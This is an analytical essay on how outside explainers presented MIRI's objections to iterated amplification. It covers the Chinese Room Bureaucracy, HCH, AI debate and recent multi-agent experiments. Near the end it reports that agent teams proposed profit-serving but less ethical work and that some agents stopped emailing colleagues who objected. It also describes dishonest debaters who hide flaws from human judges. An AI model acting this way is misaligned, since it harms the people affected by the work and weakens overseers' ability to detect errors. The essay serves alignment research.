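# How outside explainers of iterated amplification presented MIRI's objections

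## The proposal, its critics and the three explainers

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that become far more capable than people while still trying to do what their operators want. A person works with many copies of the current AI, so that the group does better than the person could alone. A new AI then learns to match the group, and the person starts again with copies of the new one. In spring 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote at length about why he expected the scheme to fail.

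Many people who followed AI safety in 2018 learned about iterated amplification from outside explainers rather than from Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ajeya Cotra had written a short explainer, Alex Zhu wrote a FAQ, and Rohin Shah summarised the discussion, including Yudkowsky's part, in a weekly newsletter. Two years later, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) still counted Cotra's post and Zhu's FAQ among the main resources on the subject. How these texts presented Yudkowsky's objections matters because readers who went no further would judge the scheme by whatever version of the objections they found there.

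### Amplify, distil, repeat

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, starts from a trade-off. A developer who wants an AI to be a better personal assistant than any human could let it act, reward it now and then according to how people like the eventual consequences, and leave it to work out the rest. The developer could also have it infer people's deep, long-term values from their behaviour. Either way, the AI may find strategies that no person would have thought of. But nobody can specify the goal exactly, so the AI ends up pursuing an approximation of it. Even an approximation that is almost right could lead to disaster when a capable system optimises hard for it.

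At the other end of the range, the AI copies an expert, or infers only people's short-term aims, or earns a reward for each step according to how reasonable a person finds that step. Such an AI stays close to known human behaviour, which cuts the risk a good deal, though Cotra does not claim that it removes it. The AI also stays close to human ability. So if only these narrow methods keep an AI aligned, how could anyone build one that is both aligned and much better than the best humans? ("Aligned" has Christiano's sense throughout: the AI is trying to do what its operator wants, though it may still make mistakes.)

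Cotra explains the amplification step using the example of an assistant. The overseer, meaning whoever supplies the examples or judgments for training, is a human, H. H trains a first model, A[0], to imitate how H does tasks such as understanding instructions, writing emails and putting together a meeting schedule. A[0] can do nothing that H cannot, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies at once. H asks one copy to find a time for the client's team meetings, another to handle the client's lunch order and a third to handle the client's budget, then combines the results. Cotra calls H and these copies working together Amplify(H, A[0]). This group is slower and takes more resources to run than a single copy of A[0], but it makes better decisions than H would alone.

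In the distillation step, the group takes over H's place as overseer and a new model, A[1], learns to reproduce quickly what the group decides slowly. H then works with copies of A[1], the enlarged group oversees the training of A[2], and so on. Cotra's pseudocode for the whole procedure is four lines long:

```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
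```

The second line puzzled some readers, because the worked example begins with a model that already imitates H and the pseudocode begins with a random one. A commenter under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explained, it seems correctly, that random assistants are useless, so H ignores them on the first pass and does the job alone, and the first distillation yields a copy of H. H is the same person throughout and only the assistants improve, so the code should not replace H at every round, though another commenter thought it should.

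A third comment shows how fast the scheme could grow. Suppose A[0] is no help, each group consists of H and two copies of the latest model, and each new model imitates its group perfectly. Then A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates a person with two such helpers, or three people, and A[3] imitates seven. Each round doubles the previous number and adds one, so A[n] stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people. After twenty rounds that is more than a million, although H never managed more than two assistants. This calculation assumes perfect imitation, which nobody expects of a real system.

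Cotra cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a precedent. Its neural network proposes promising moves, and a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses those proposals to explore how the game might continue and find better moves than the network would have picked unaided. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices. A better network improves the search, and the cycle repeats until the network can learn nothing more from the search's corrections. In Cotra's terms, the search amplifies the network and the training distils the search. She notes that tree search is a fixed algorithm and programmers understand why it improves on the network's first guess, whereas a person has to direct amplification interactively, possibly without a fixed recipe.

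In this account, "distillation" covers two kinds of training. The new model may be trained to copy what the group does or to earn the group's approval. Cotra allows for both as narrow methods, though her main example uses copying. The commenter who supplied the arithmetic considered copying safe and approval training unsafe, and asked for the two to have separate names.

The other is the starting level. Cotra assumes that A[0] reaches nearly human ability, and acknowledges that this takes a much more powerful kind of imitation than existed at the time. A later commenter called the assumption misleading as a description of Christiano's plan. The commenter cited a thread in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it, and added that, as far as they could tell, nobody had.

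Cotra presents the scheme as a template, with slots for an amplification procedure and a distillation procedure that nobody yet knew how to build. She lists three conditions that it seems to need, and adds that they are probably not enough:

- **Distillation preserves alignment.** Given an aligned overseer, narrow training methods can produce a much faster AI that behaves as the overseer would have behaved. The training neither introduces harmful aims nor loses anything important that the overseer values.
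- **Amplification preserves alignment.** Given an aligned AI, there is some way of combining many calls to it that reliably keeps harmful aims out.
- **Some humans can amplify themselves without limit.** There is a threshold of general ability above which a person could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given similarly intelligent assistants and as much time and memory as the work takes. At least some human experts are above it.

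A non-profit called Ought was gathering evidence on the conditions about amplification and human ability. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect the finished AI to cost about as much to run as its rivals, since it is just another trained model. She leaves open how much it would cost to train.

In the months that matter here, the cases for and against the scheme rested almost entirely on argument, and very little of either had been tested experimentally. OpenAI, Christiano's employer, announced the technique that autumn in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which described the idea as in its very early stages, with results only on simple toy problems.

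### Christiano, Yudkowsky and MIRI in 2018

Christiano came to AI safety from theoretical computer science. He took a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to work on alignment at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). In the spring of 2018 he ran a contest, *Prize for probable problems*, that paid for good arguments that his approach would not work. The largest listed award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for a post and the surrounding discussion on why an AI might struggle to learn corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and help the operator stay in charge, in small pieces. Yudkowsky was the most prominent of several critics.

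Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and was its best-known writer. The institute worked mainly on mathematical theory and did little work on training neural networks. It studied questions such as how an AI could trust a modified version of itself and how a reasoner with limited computing power should handle uncertainty about logical facts. The two men therefore disagreed about what alignment researchers should work on, as well as about the proposal.

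MIRI and Christiano were on good terms despite their disagreement. In its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI pointed readers to two of Christiano's new essays and relayed his offer of $120,000 in total for independent researchers with promising alignment projects. Yudkowsky was writing his critique that month.

Yudkowsky describes that critique, "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" (hereafter "the memo"), as a basically unedited summary of his take on the approach. He questions, among other things, whether many limited agents can combine into an aligned whole and whether anyone could collect enough human examples to train on. Christiano's replies appear in the memo directly after the passages they answer.

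Yudkowsky argues against the approach as described in two texts, which are named in the opening lines on MIRI's blog (2018). They are an older text known as "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which is Cotra's explainer.

### What the explainers set out to do

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded AI safety research. Her explainer, which she calls a high-level outline, was a guest post on Christiano's own blog. She names no opponents and takes no side in a controversy. Her closing list of conditions shows where the scheme could break, but she doesn't say that anyone thinks it will.

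Zhu, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as "zhukeepa", had the narrower purpose of clearing up common misunderstandings of the agenda, including Zhu's own. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) is not meant as an introduction or an airtight defence. Zhu checked with Christiano many times, and Christiano endorsed the result. Zhu openly considers the agenda one of the most exciting in the field.

At about the same time, though, Zhu published a separate post arguing for the importance of MIRI's mathematical problems, so it would be wrong to call Zhu a partisan against MIRI. The FAQ also refers readers to Cotra for an introduction and to Yudkowsky's memo, among other things, for good earlier discussion.

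Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the newsletter in April 2018 as a way for people in AI safety to keep up with research. Shah first wrote weekly summaries for colleagues there and then opened them to the public. A typical entry has a summary of someone else's work, followed by Shah's own short opinion under a separate label.

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah says the original goal was to tell researchers what to read. He now aims to make his longer summaries informative enough that most people don't need to open the source. Readers who rely on the summary alone will miss anything it leaves out.

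In the retrospective, Shah considers whether the newsletter might spread a belief through the field merely by repeating it. The likeliest example he can think of is his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety". (Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought many of the same worries to a wide public.) This suggests that any errors in Shah's summaries of Yudkowsky would tend to go against Yudkowsky, though it doesn't show that he summarised him badly. Shah also guards against this to some extent by declaring his leaning and keeping his opinions under their own heading.

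### The order of events

Cotra's explainer was public by 5 March 2018, when habryka (2018) linked to it from LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* and praised it as very understandable. Yudkowsky wrote the memo on 16 March, so Cotra cannot be blamed for leaving it out. She may have heard some of the objections in conversation, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had already argued about them in person, but she had no obligation to report private discussions.

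MIRI published the memo, with Christiano's replies, on 19 May. Two days later Shah sent out issue 7 of the newsletter with a summary of the memo near the top, so some compression is to be expected. The audience was small but well chosen. Shah's retrospective lists 238 subscribers by issue 4 and 328 at issue 14, so issue 7 probably reached between 238 and 328 people by email, plus whoever saw it on LessWrong.

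Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July, six weeks after the memo, which left time to address it. The FAQ recommends the memo, so Zhu had read it. Zhu left out any missing parts of Yudkowsky's case by choice, or because Zhu did not consider them common confusions.

The next day, Shah (2018) recommended the FAQ in *Alignment Newsletter #13* but declined to summarise it, saying it was long and covered a lot. The newsletter therefore included none of the FAQ's arguments.

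Cotra's explainer appeared again, in full, on LessWrong on 30 November 2018, as part of a series on iterated amplification (LessWrong 2018). The memo had been public for half a year by then, but the text still did not mention it. If this is a fault, it lies less with Cotra than with the decision to reuse an old introduction unchanged. Readers who first learned of the scheme through that series began with a description that predated its best-known critique.

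The three explainers were not independent of one another. Zhu thanks Shah, Christiano and four others for suggestions on the FAQ, but not Yudkowsky. Zhu recommends Cotra, and Shah recommends Zhu and summarised Cotra's post with approval when it reappeared. If all three play down the same objection, that is weaker evidence about the objection than three separate readings would be, because they may have picked up the same view of it, in part from Christiano.

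### How to tell whether a retelling is faithful

"Fair" is vague, so it helps to break it into questions that a reader can check against the memo.

1. Is the objection present at all? A stated condition does not count as an objection. "Amplification must preserve alignment" is something both sides accept. The objection is the claim that it will not, together with a reason.
2. Does the explainer attribute it? A worry that appears as an anonymous question looks like a beginner's confusion, and the same worry under Yudkowsky's name looks like a dispute between experts.
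3. Does the reason survive? It is possible to report a conclusion accurately and drop the argument that made it worth taking seriously, and then the reply has nothing to answer.
4. Does the strength survive? Yudkowsky calls the difficulties severe. "This remains an open problem" may be about the same difficulty, yet it leaves the reader far more hopeful.
5. Who has the last word? In a FAQ the sceptic asks and the author answers, so the format itself favours the answer. The newsletter puts Christiano's response after each of Yudkowsky's points and Shah's opinion after both. Christiano often has the last word in the memo too, so the order alone proves little. It matters more when the reply comes through whole and the objection does not.

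These questions draw on a stricter standard, the ideological Turing test. The economist Bryan Caplan coined the term on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could state the conservative case in economics but conservatives could not state the liberal one. Caplan replied that this could be tested by putting an impostor in a chat room with five sincere believers, letting people on the believers' side question them for an hour, and having the questioners vote on who is faking. The impostor passes by stating the view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan thought this ability was a real sign of objectivity, though an imperfect one, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

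Passing the test is different from steelmanning, which *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* defines as addressing a stronger version of someone's argument than the one they gave. An explainer who strengthened a weak objection of Yudkowsky's without saying so might help readers, but those readers would mistake the explainer's argument for Yudkowsky's.

Nobody ran Caplan's experiment on Cotra, Zhu or Shah. The nearest substitute is to compare each retelling with the memo and judge whether Yudkowsky would have accepted it as his own view, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

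Near the top of the memo, Yudkowsky says that he cannot claim to pass the test for Christiano's view and that he may be attacking a straw version of his own making. Where he got the scheme wrong, correcting him should not count as softening the objection, provided the explainer first tells the reader what the objection was.

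## Whether many small thinkers add up to a capable and aligned whole

Amplification works only if a group can do more than any of its members and still share their goals. In the memo, Yudkowsky doubts that a group can do either, and he thinks the obvious way to resolve the first doubt makes the second worse.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

He begins with a point on which he expects Christiano to agree. A system of aligned parts is not always aligned, so something more than "the parts are aligned" has to carry their good intentions up to the whole. Set out in steps, his argument that amplification lacks this something runs as follows:

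1. An agent's good intentions reach only what the agent understands.
2. In a large group of short-lived agents, each with a fragment of the work, nobody has a full view of which actions have which consequences, or why.
3. To be far more capable than its members, the group has to understand things that no member understands.
4. So the members' intentions do not govern what the group does with that understanding, and the group need not share them.

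The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room's replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that following such rules is not enough to understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. But then the man's own preferences don't affect what the room says. If the room orders dinner, for example, his taste in food has no effect on the order.

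Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano on what a big group of small aligned agents would look like before distillation compresses it into one model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, with no idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name he said Christiano found amusing but perhaps not unfair.

The memo's second version of the argument uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation by reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. Suppose that kind and honest people work the parts of such a machine by hand. Their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Letting them write a different symbol whenever their conscience told them to would not help, because they cannot tell from the symbols whether the program is doing good or harm.

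Yudkowsky says only that having aligned parts is not enough reason to trust the whole, and that he does not know what narrower assumption Christiano wants to rely on instead. These objections do not prove that an amplified group would be misaligned.

### From arithmetic to a new algorithm in one-day lives

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name something that an amplified group could not do. Yudkowsky's example was inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

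Training a network means adjusting its numerical weights until its errors shrink. The ordinary method finds the slope of the error for each weight and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A better step would also account for how the slope changes. This information is recorded in a table called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses this information without writing out the table, by calculating the table's effect on one direction at a time.

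Yudkowsky's challenge is to explain how any number of agents could arrive at Hessian-free optimization when each runs for at most one day in total, starts out knowing concrete arithmetic, and is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He admits that the method was already slightly out of date, but he chose it because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives someone who has never studied calculus some idea of a second derivative, but Yudkowsky knows of nothing comparable that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone to build with it. Even if such a metaphor existed, whoever thought of it would almost certainly need to know calculus.

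As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, the one-day limit existed because nobody could collect enough training examples of human work if each one took a month. He had also gathered that a realistic version would start with agents duller than the average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, but he believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things.

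Yudkowsky also objects to the comparison with AlphaGo, the central analogy of Cotra's explainer. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so training always has an outside standard. He imagines a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs that one for longer still, and trains again. If the original network stops improving at some level however long it runs, its successors will stop there too, because nothing outside them shows whether they are playing well. Amplification also lacks an outside standard, so it can bring out only the ability the starting agent already has within it. Cotra does not mention this among the differences between Go and amplification.

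These doubts about ability lead back to the doubt about alignment. If the one-day agents never invent the method, amplification has failed. If they do invent it, the only way Yudkowsky can see for them to do it is to carry out, step by step, a program that amounts to an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities) while understanding it no better than a dog would. Whether the whole is aligned then depends on the program's goals.

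He also considers that a very large group might in effect search for whatever earns the approval of the people inside it. He expects a process much cleverer than those people to get their approval by manipulating them.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano bases his case on the source of misalignment, not on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, meaning some process in the system that selects for results the operator does not want. He would therefore start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat.

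This reply gives Yudkowsky the narrower assumption he asked for, that people can combine agents without introducing harmful optimization. But if no member understands what the group is working out, it is hard to see which member would notice that the optimization had turned harmful. Christiano concedes that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization and that the scheme would then have made no progress. He thinks the disagreement is about whether cognitive work can be broken into suitable pieces.

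On the Go example, he agrees that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He does not consider this a strong objection because he thinks that people, even those with little time, eventually converge on good enough answers.

He responded to the Hessian-free challenge by proposing to run the experiment. He would not try that exact task, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought tasks that looked even harder to him were possible. He first wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as harder. Such an experiment could refute the doubt about ability, but would not by itself resolve the doubt about alignment, since a group that succeeded might have done so in just the way Yudkowsky fears.

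### The two doubts in the explainers

Cotra wrote *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* before the memo existed, but she already treats both of Yudkowsky's subjects as conditions for success. Her reason for optimism about alignment comes earlier, in the personal assistant example, where she reasons from the parts to the whole. Because each copy of A[0] still makes each decision as a human assistant would, she writes, "we can hope" that the group preserves alignment. In the next paragraph she assumes the group is aligned and, on that basis, hopes that A[1] will be aligned too.

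The example makes the inference look safer than it is, because H hands out a calendar, a lunch order and a budget, and understands all three. Yudkowsky's objection is weak in the first round but strong in a later one, when the answers H receives summarise work equivalent to that of a million people.

Her formal second condition, that amplification preserves alignment, no longer depends on how each copy behaves. It requires only that some way of combining the copies keeps harmful aims out, which is close to Christiano's position in his replies. The formal version leaves out the reasons someone might doubt that the condition holds.

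The third condition, that some human experts can amplify themselves without limit, allows those experts all the time they need. This does not conflict with the Hessian-free challenge, which is about people who each have only a day. An expert who could succeed in a thousand years would satisfy Cotra's condition, but that would not show whether many people working for a day each could succeed in the same total time. One reader of the LessWrong copy called the assumption very interesting and asked whether there was any research on it.

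In question 1.2.1 of *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, an unnamed sceptic accepts that the first agent is aligned but asks why anyone should trust a collection of such agents. Zhu agrees that problems can emerge and gives an example in which an operator wants YouTube to earn more money. One team proposes more views as a subgoal, and a second team pursues views without knowing what they are for, for instance by counting each view three times.

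This example fits the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument, since the second team doesn't see how its work relates to the goal. But the problem is poor coordination, and a sentence of explanation would fix it, because anyone on either team can understand why triple-counted views earn no money. In Yudkowsky's case, a fuller explanation would not help, because the members could not understand it.

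Zhu's remedies suit the milder problem. Reliability amplification combines agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right almost always. In the simplest version, a majority vote among three such agents is right 89.6% of the time if they err independently. Voting helps when each voter can usually recognise the right answer, but Yudkowsky says the members cannot do this. Security amplification reduces the set of inputs, such as a strangely compelling argument, that would make the group "go insane". Zhu adds that preserving alignment through amplification remains an open question.

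Zhu comes closer to the memo much further down, in a list of the main open problems. The last item is whether people can safely decompose every task they care about without in effect building an aligned AGI "out of human transistors". Human transistors would help run a program without understanding it, so this is the same idea as the Chinese Room Bureaucracy. Zhu presents the list as Christiano's and doesn't explain the phrase, so a reader who hasn't seen the memo could easily overlook it.

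Shah is the only one of the three who attributes the doubts to Yudkowsky, and he gives each a sentence or two. He reduces the first to the statement that aligned agents interacting do not necessarily produce aligned behaviour, leaving out the reason, which was the point about understanding. He also changes Christiano's reply slightly. Christiano wrote that his goal was to combine agents without harmful optimization, but Shah treats the absence of pressure towards misalignment as a fact about the scheme and gives it as the reason for optimism.

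In presenting the second doubt, Shah keeps the Hessian-free example and the starting point in arithmetic but drops the one-day limit. This omission makes the challenge look weaker than it is, because humanity as a whole did get from arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization. Shah himself takes this doubt seriously. He has a weak intuition that many important tasks do not decompose easily, and is optimistic that researchers can find out by experiment.

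### Two billion years of reflection

Zhu argues that the whole could be capable because all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. A reasoner above some threshold could therefore reach any insight by reflecting for long enough. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks most humans who exceed some level of intelligence are above this threshold and chimpanzees are below it. To make the argument less counterintuitive, Zhu works out how long a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic would need to prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

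| Who is thinking | Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| IQ 180 | could do it in 2,000 years from arithmetic alone | 2,000 years |
| IQ 160 | needs 100 years for each year of the person above | 200,000 years |
| IQ 140 | the same | 20 million years |
| IQ 120 | the same | 2 billion years |

The multiplication is right, and the particular numbers hardly matter. If each exchange rate were 1,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the answer would be 2 trillion years, which is still finite. The conclusion depends on the premise that an exchange rate exists at each step, so that enough extra time always makes up for less ability. If the person on one row could have even one idea that the person below could never have, the time needed on the lower row would be infinite. The calculation was meant to answer whether time can always make up for less ability, but it assumes from the start that it can.

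Zhu supports only the first row, by pointing out that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. They did so as a community that taught its findings to the young. If chimpanzees fall below the threshold, the exchange rate must stop holding somewhere between humans and chimpanzees. The calculation doesn't show where this happens, or why it should be below an IQ of 120, let alone below the 90 that Yudkowsky had in mind.

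The larger problem is that the calculation concerns one person who thinks for two billion years and remembers what they have learned. Yudkowsky was already willing to believe in long-lived thinkers. His challenge splits those two billion years into about 730 billion days and gives each day to a new person who starts out knowing arithmetic. Someone late in the sequence would have one day to absorb what some 700 billion predecessors had found out and then add to it.

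### Weak and strong HCH

The FAQ's best answer is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Zhu imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh in effect consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of deciding where to go on holiday. One copy of you asks a second to look up flight prices, a third to compare climates and a fourth to check travel restrictions, and each can ask copies of its own.

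In *weak* HCH, people can only ask and answer questions. Zhu thinks it can already do a great deal. A copy of a person can make some progress on a problem, then pass its notes to a fresh copy and ask it to continue, so the tree of copies can imitate one person thinking for a long time. It can then imitate a team of such people, and teams of teams, up to an economy the size of America's. A mathematical problem can be split into "list some angles of attack" and "try each one", and listing angles can be turned into "find a similar problem that you have solved before".

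Passing on notes helps with the one-day limit, but only if a day is long enough to read the notes and add to them. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that the agents would have to write textbooks that a person can read in a day. This may not be possible for some subjects.

Zhu addresses this difficulty in question 2.2.5, which asks how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. Zhu says weak HCH would struggle, but *strong* HCH might manage it. In strong HCH, the people can also talk to each other directly and read and write to a shared memory, and the system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Zhu adds that Christiano now means the strong version by HCH. The knowledge of calculus would be stored in the shared memory, and the people would be workers in a higher-level thinking system, like ants in a colony. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details.

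The doubts about ability and alignment are hard to answer together. If every person in the tree has to understand the question in front of them, their good intentions can guide their work, but the group may never get as far as the rocket. If they may also execute any computation, the group can compute anything computable, but its members are again kind and honest people operating a machine whose program they cannot read, much as an ant doesn't understand its colony. Allowing any computation therefore answers the doubt about ability but also supplies a premise that Yudkowsky's argument about alignment needs.

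A reader of the FAQ could easily miss this, because the relevant passages are in three different chapters. The question about trusting a group of aligned agents is in the chapter on alignment, where Zhu uses the YouTube example. The ant colony is in the chapter on usefulness, as an encouraging sign of what the system can do. That chapter opens with a part on whether the system can be both safe and useful, but its questions are about how well an assistant would know its operator's values and avoid disasters. The human transistors are in a third chapter. Zhu never points out that the ants might be a problem for the answer to question 1.2.1.

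Zhu has a partial defence. The box in an HCH should hold a careful AI assistant rather than a person, and no AI that the training produces ever thinks like an HCH. Only the group at each round of amplification, a single overseer with a set of helpers, resembles one, so nobody would ever assemble the ant colony. Zhu also expects most of the safety to come from inspecting each new model's reasoning, not from how the group is put together. But each helper has learned from an earlier group, which had helpers of its own, so the overseer may still receive conclusions too hard to follow even if someone spelled them out.

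Christiano must then be hoping for something in between, where hard tasks can be split so that each piece makes sense to whoever handles it, yet the pieces together achieve more than any one handler could. Whether the tasks that matter can be split this way is partly an empirical question.

### What the experiments have found

In 2018 both Cotra and Zhu looked to Ought for evidence. Zhu hoped Ought would end up with many public examples of people breaking tasks down. Neither said what result would count against iterated amplification.

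AI debate is a related proposal by Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Christiano. Two copies of a model argue about an answer, and each tries to narrow the discussion to one small claim that a human can judge. Barnes told Filan that debate explores the same sort of tree as HCH but follows only one path through it, which makes it much easier to test with people. Testing a tree with thirty positions takes thirty people who don't know the context, whereas a debate takes only two debaters and a judge.

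Barnes had people who knew some physics debate physics problems before judges who knew little. Some dishonest tactics could be countered. In a problem about melting icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone at one point and the ice plus an air bubble at another. With AI debaters, the judge's side could put the question to a saved copy of the debater that did not know which meaning would later help it. There was no such remedy for the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes a long series of plausible claims with a mistake somewhere among them, and the honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't find it.

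*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater says that it has none, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false. To find out which, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to do that. As in the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, the whole has a flaw that nobody working on a part can see.

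Barnes thought this made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, but cautioned that their experiments had not firmly shown it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less guarded and write that obfuscation arose naturally in that earlier work.

In their own solution, a prover splits a question into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low and, if it is right, scores by the size of the error. If one part in ten is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each part a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever part the prover disputes, the estimate will probably be off by only a tenth, so the prover scores very little by hiding the flaw.

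This protection limits the honest prover, who can be sure of winning only with *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, but if 50 studies out of 99 favour it, one wrong study is enough. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the definition of stability that had spoiled the main theorem of an earlier version.

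*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler set of rules for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive or picks a part at random, with suitable probabilities, to debate further. In the two-thirds case, if the majority claim is false, the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part. Over five levels of such claims, the chance of tracing the falsehood to the bottom is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions will very probably find it. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would mean checking about 9.5 billion small claims.

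Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better as long as they treat human judgment as a black box that answers questions. That is discouraging for chains of reasoning that fail if any link is bad. Such chains are as sensitive as an argument can be, so the method saves no work over checking every link. Zhu's premise was that hard insights come from chains of easy ones. The method can still help, because the prover needs only one stable route to the conclusion, but someone has to find that route. These results are theoretical, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models behave as its theory predicts.

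In experiments, groups have been much more capable than Yudkowsky's remark about the wheel might suggest. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small language model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. For every move, they drew several answers and accepted the first to get three votes ahead.

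A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has practically no chance of making a million moves in a row without a mistake. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the voting rule raises that chance to about 99.9%, and their system finished the puzzle without an error. But every prompt contained the strategy, and they say they were testing execution rather than insight, which is what the Hessian-free challenge is about. They leave open which important problems can't be broken into steps this small.

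Other systems split up tasks themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that keeps a long text outside its working context and calls fresh copies of itself on pieces of it, much like HCH. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5-mini used this way beat plain GPT-5 on difficult long-text tests and cost less per question. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves a counterpart of Zhu's claim about HCH, that recursion lets a model with a small working memory solve problems that need exponentially more steps than its memory can hold. The proof covers what such a structure can compute with the right rules, but not how to find those rules.

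*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that accuracy fell when the copies could call further copies. In one search task, the model stopped looking through the text and produced the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics from memory. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that several leading models, without special training, delegated only occasionally and sometimes handed a helper the exact question they had received. Training on examples of splitting tasks well helped.

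Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh the accuracy a single agent loses as its context fills up against the information a team loses at every handover. They measured both losses for ledger reconciliation and predicted that a team would do better beyond about 10 steps, which it did at 20, 50 and 100. They also cite a study in which an expert-designed split raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams failed at it. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from whoever understands the task well enough to divide it. For step-by-step planning, where each decision depends on the last, they cite performance losses of up to 70% from adding agents.

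None of these studies reproduces Yudkowsky's challenge, in which the agents start with only arithmetic. A group of language models trained on mathematics textbooks already has most of what those agents would have to discover.

There is less evidence on alignment, and it favours Yudkowsky more. Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work into small pieces improves safety, because an agent with a narrow view and a narrow job is easier to audit and has fewer chances to collude. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a drawback to the narrow view in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks that pitted profit against ethics to single AI agents and to teams of agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On average, the teams' work served the client better but was less ethical. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came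 from teams, scored the teams' consultancy proposals at 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1 and the single agents' at 0.72.

The transcripts suggest why the teams behaved worse than the single agents. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without mentioning any. Some agents then stopped emailing the colleagues who objected. This supports the first two premises of Yudkowsky's argument fairly directly. Christiano could reply that the teams were under a specific optimization pressure, the client's wish for profit, but the single agents were under the same pressure and behaved better.

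With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical penalty for working in a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and almost vanished in a task about treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.142 in a task about recommending news. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two of OpenAI's models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can also push whole populations of individually aligned agents into misaligned positions and keep them there. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that such studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

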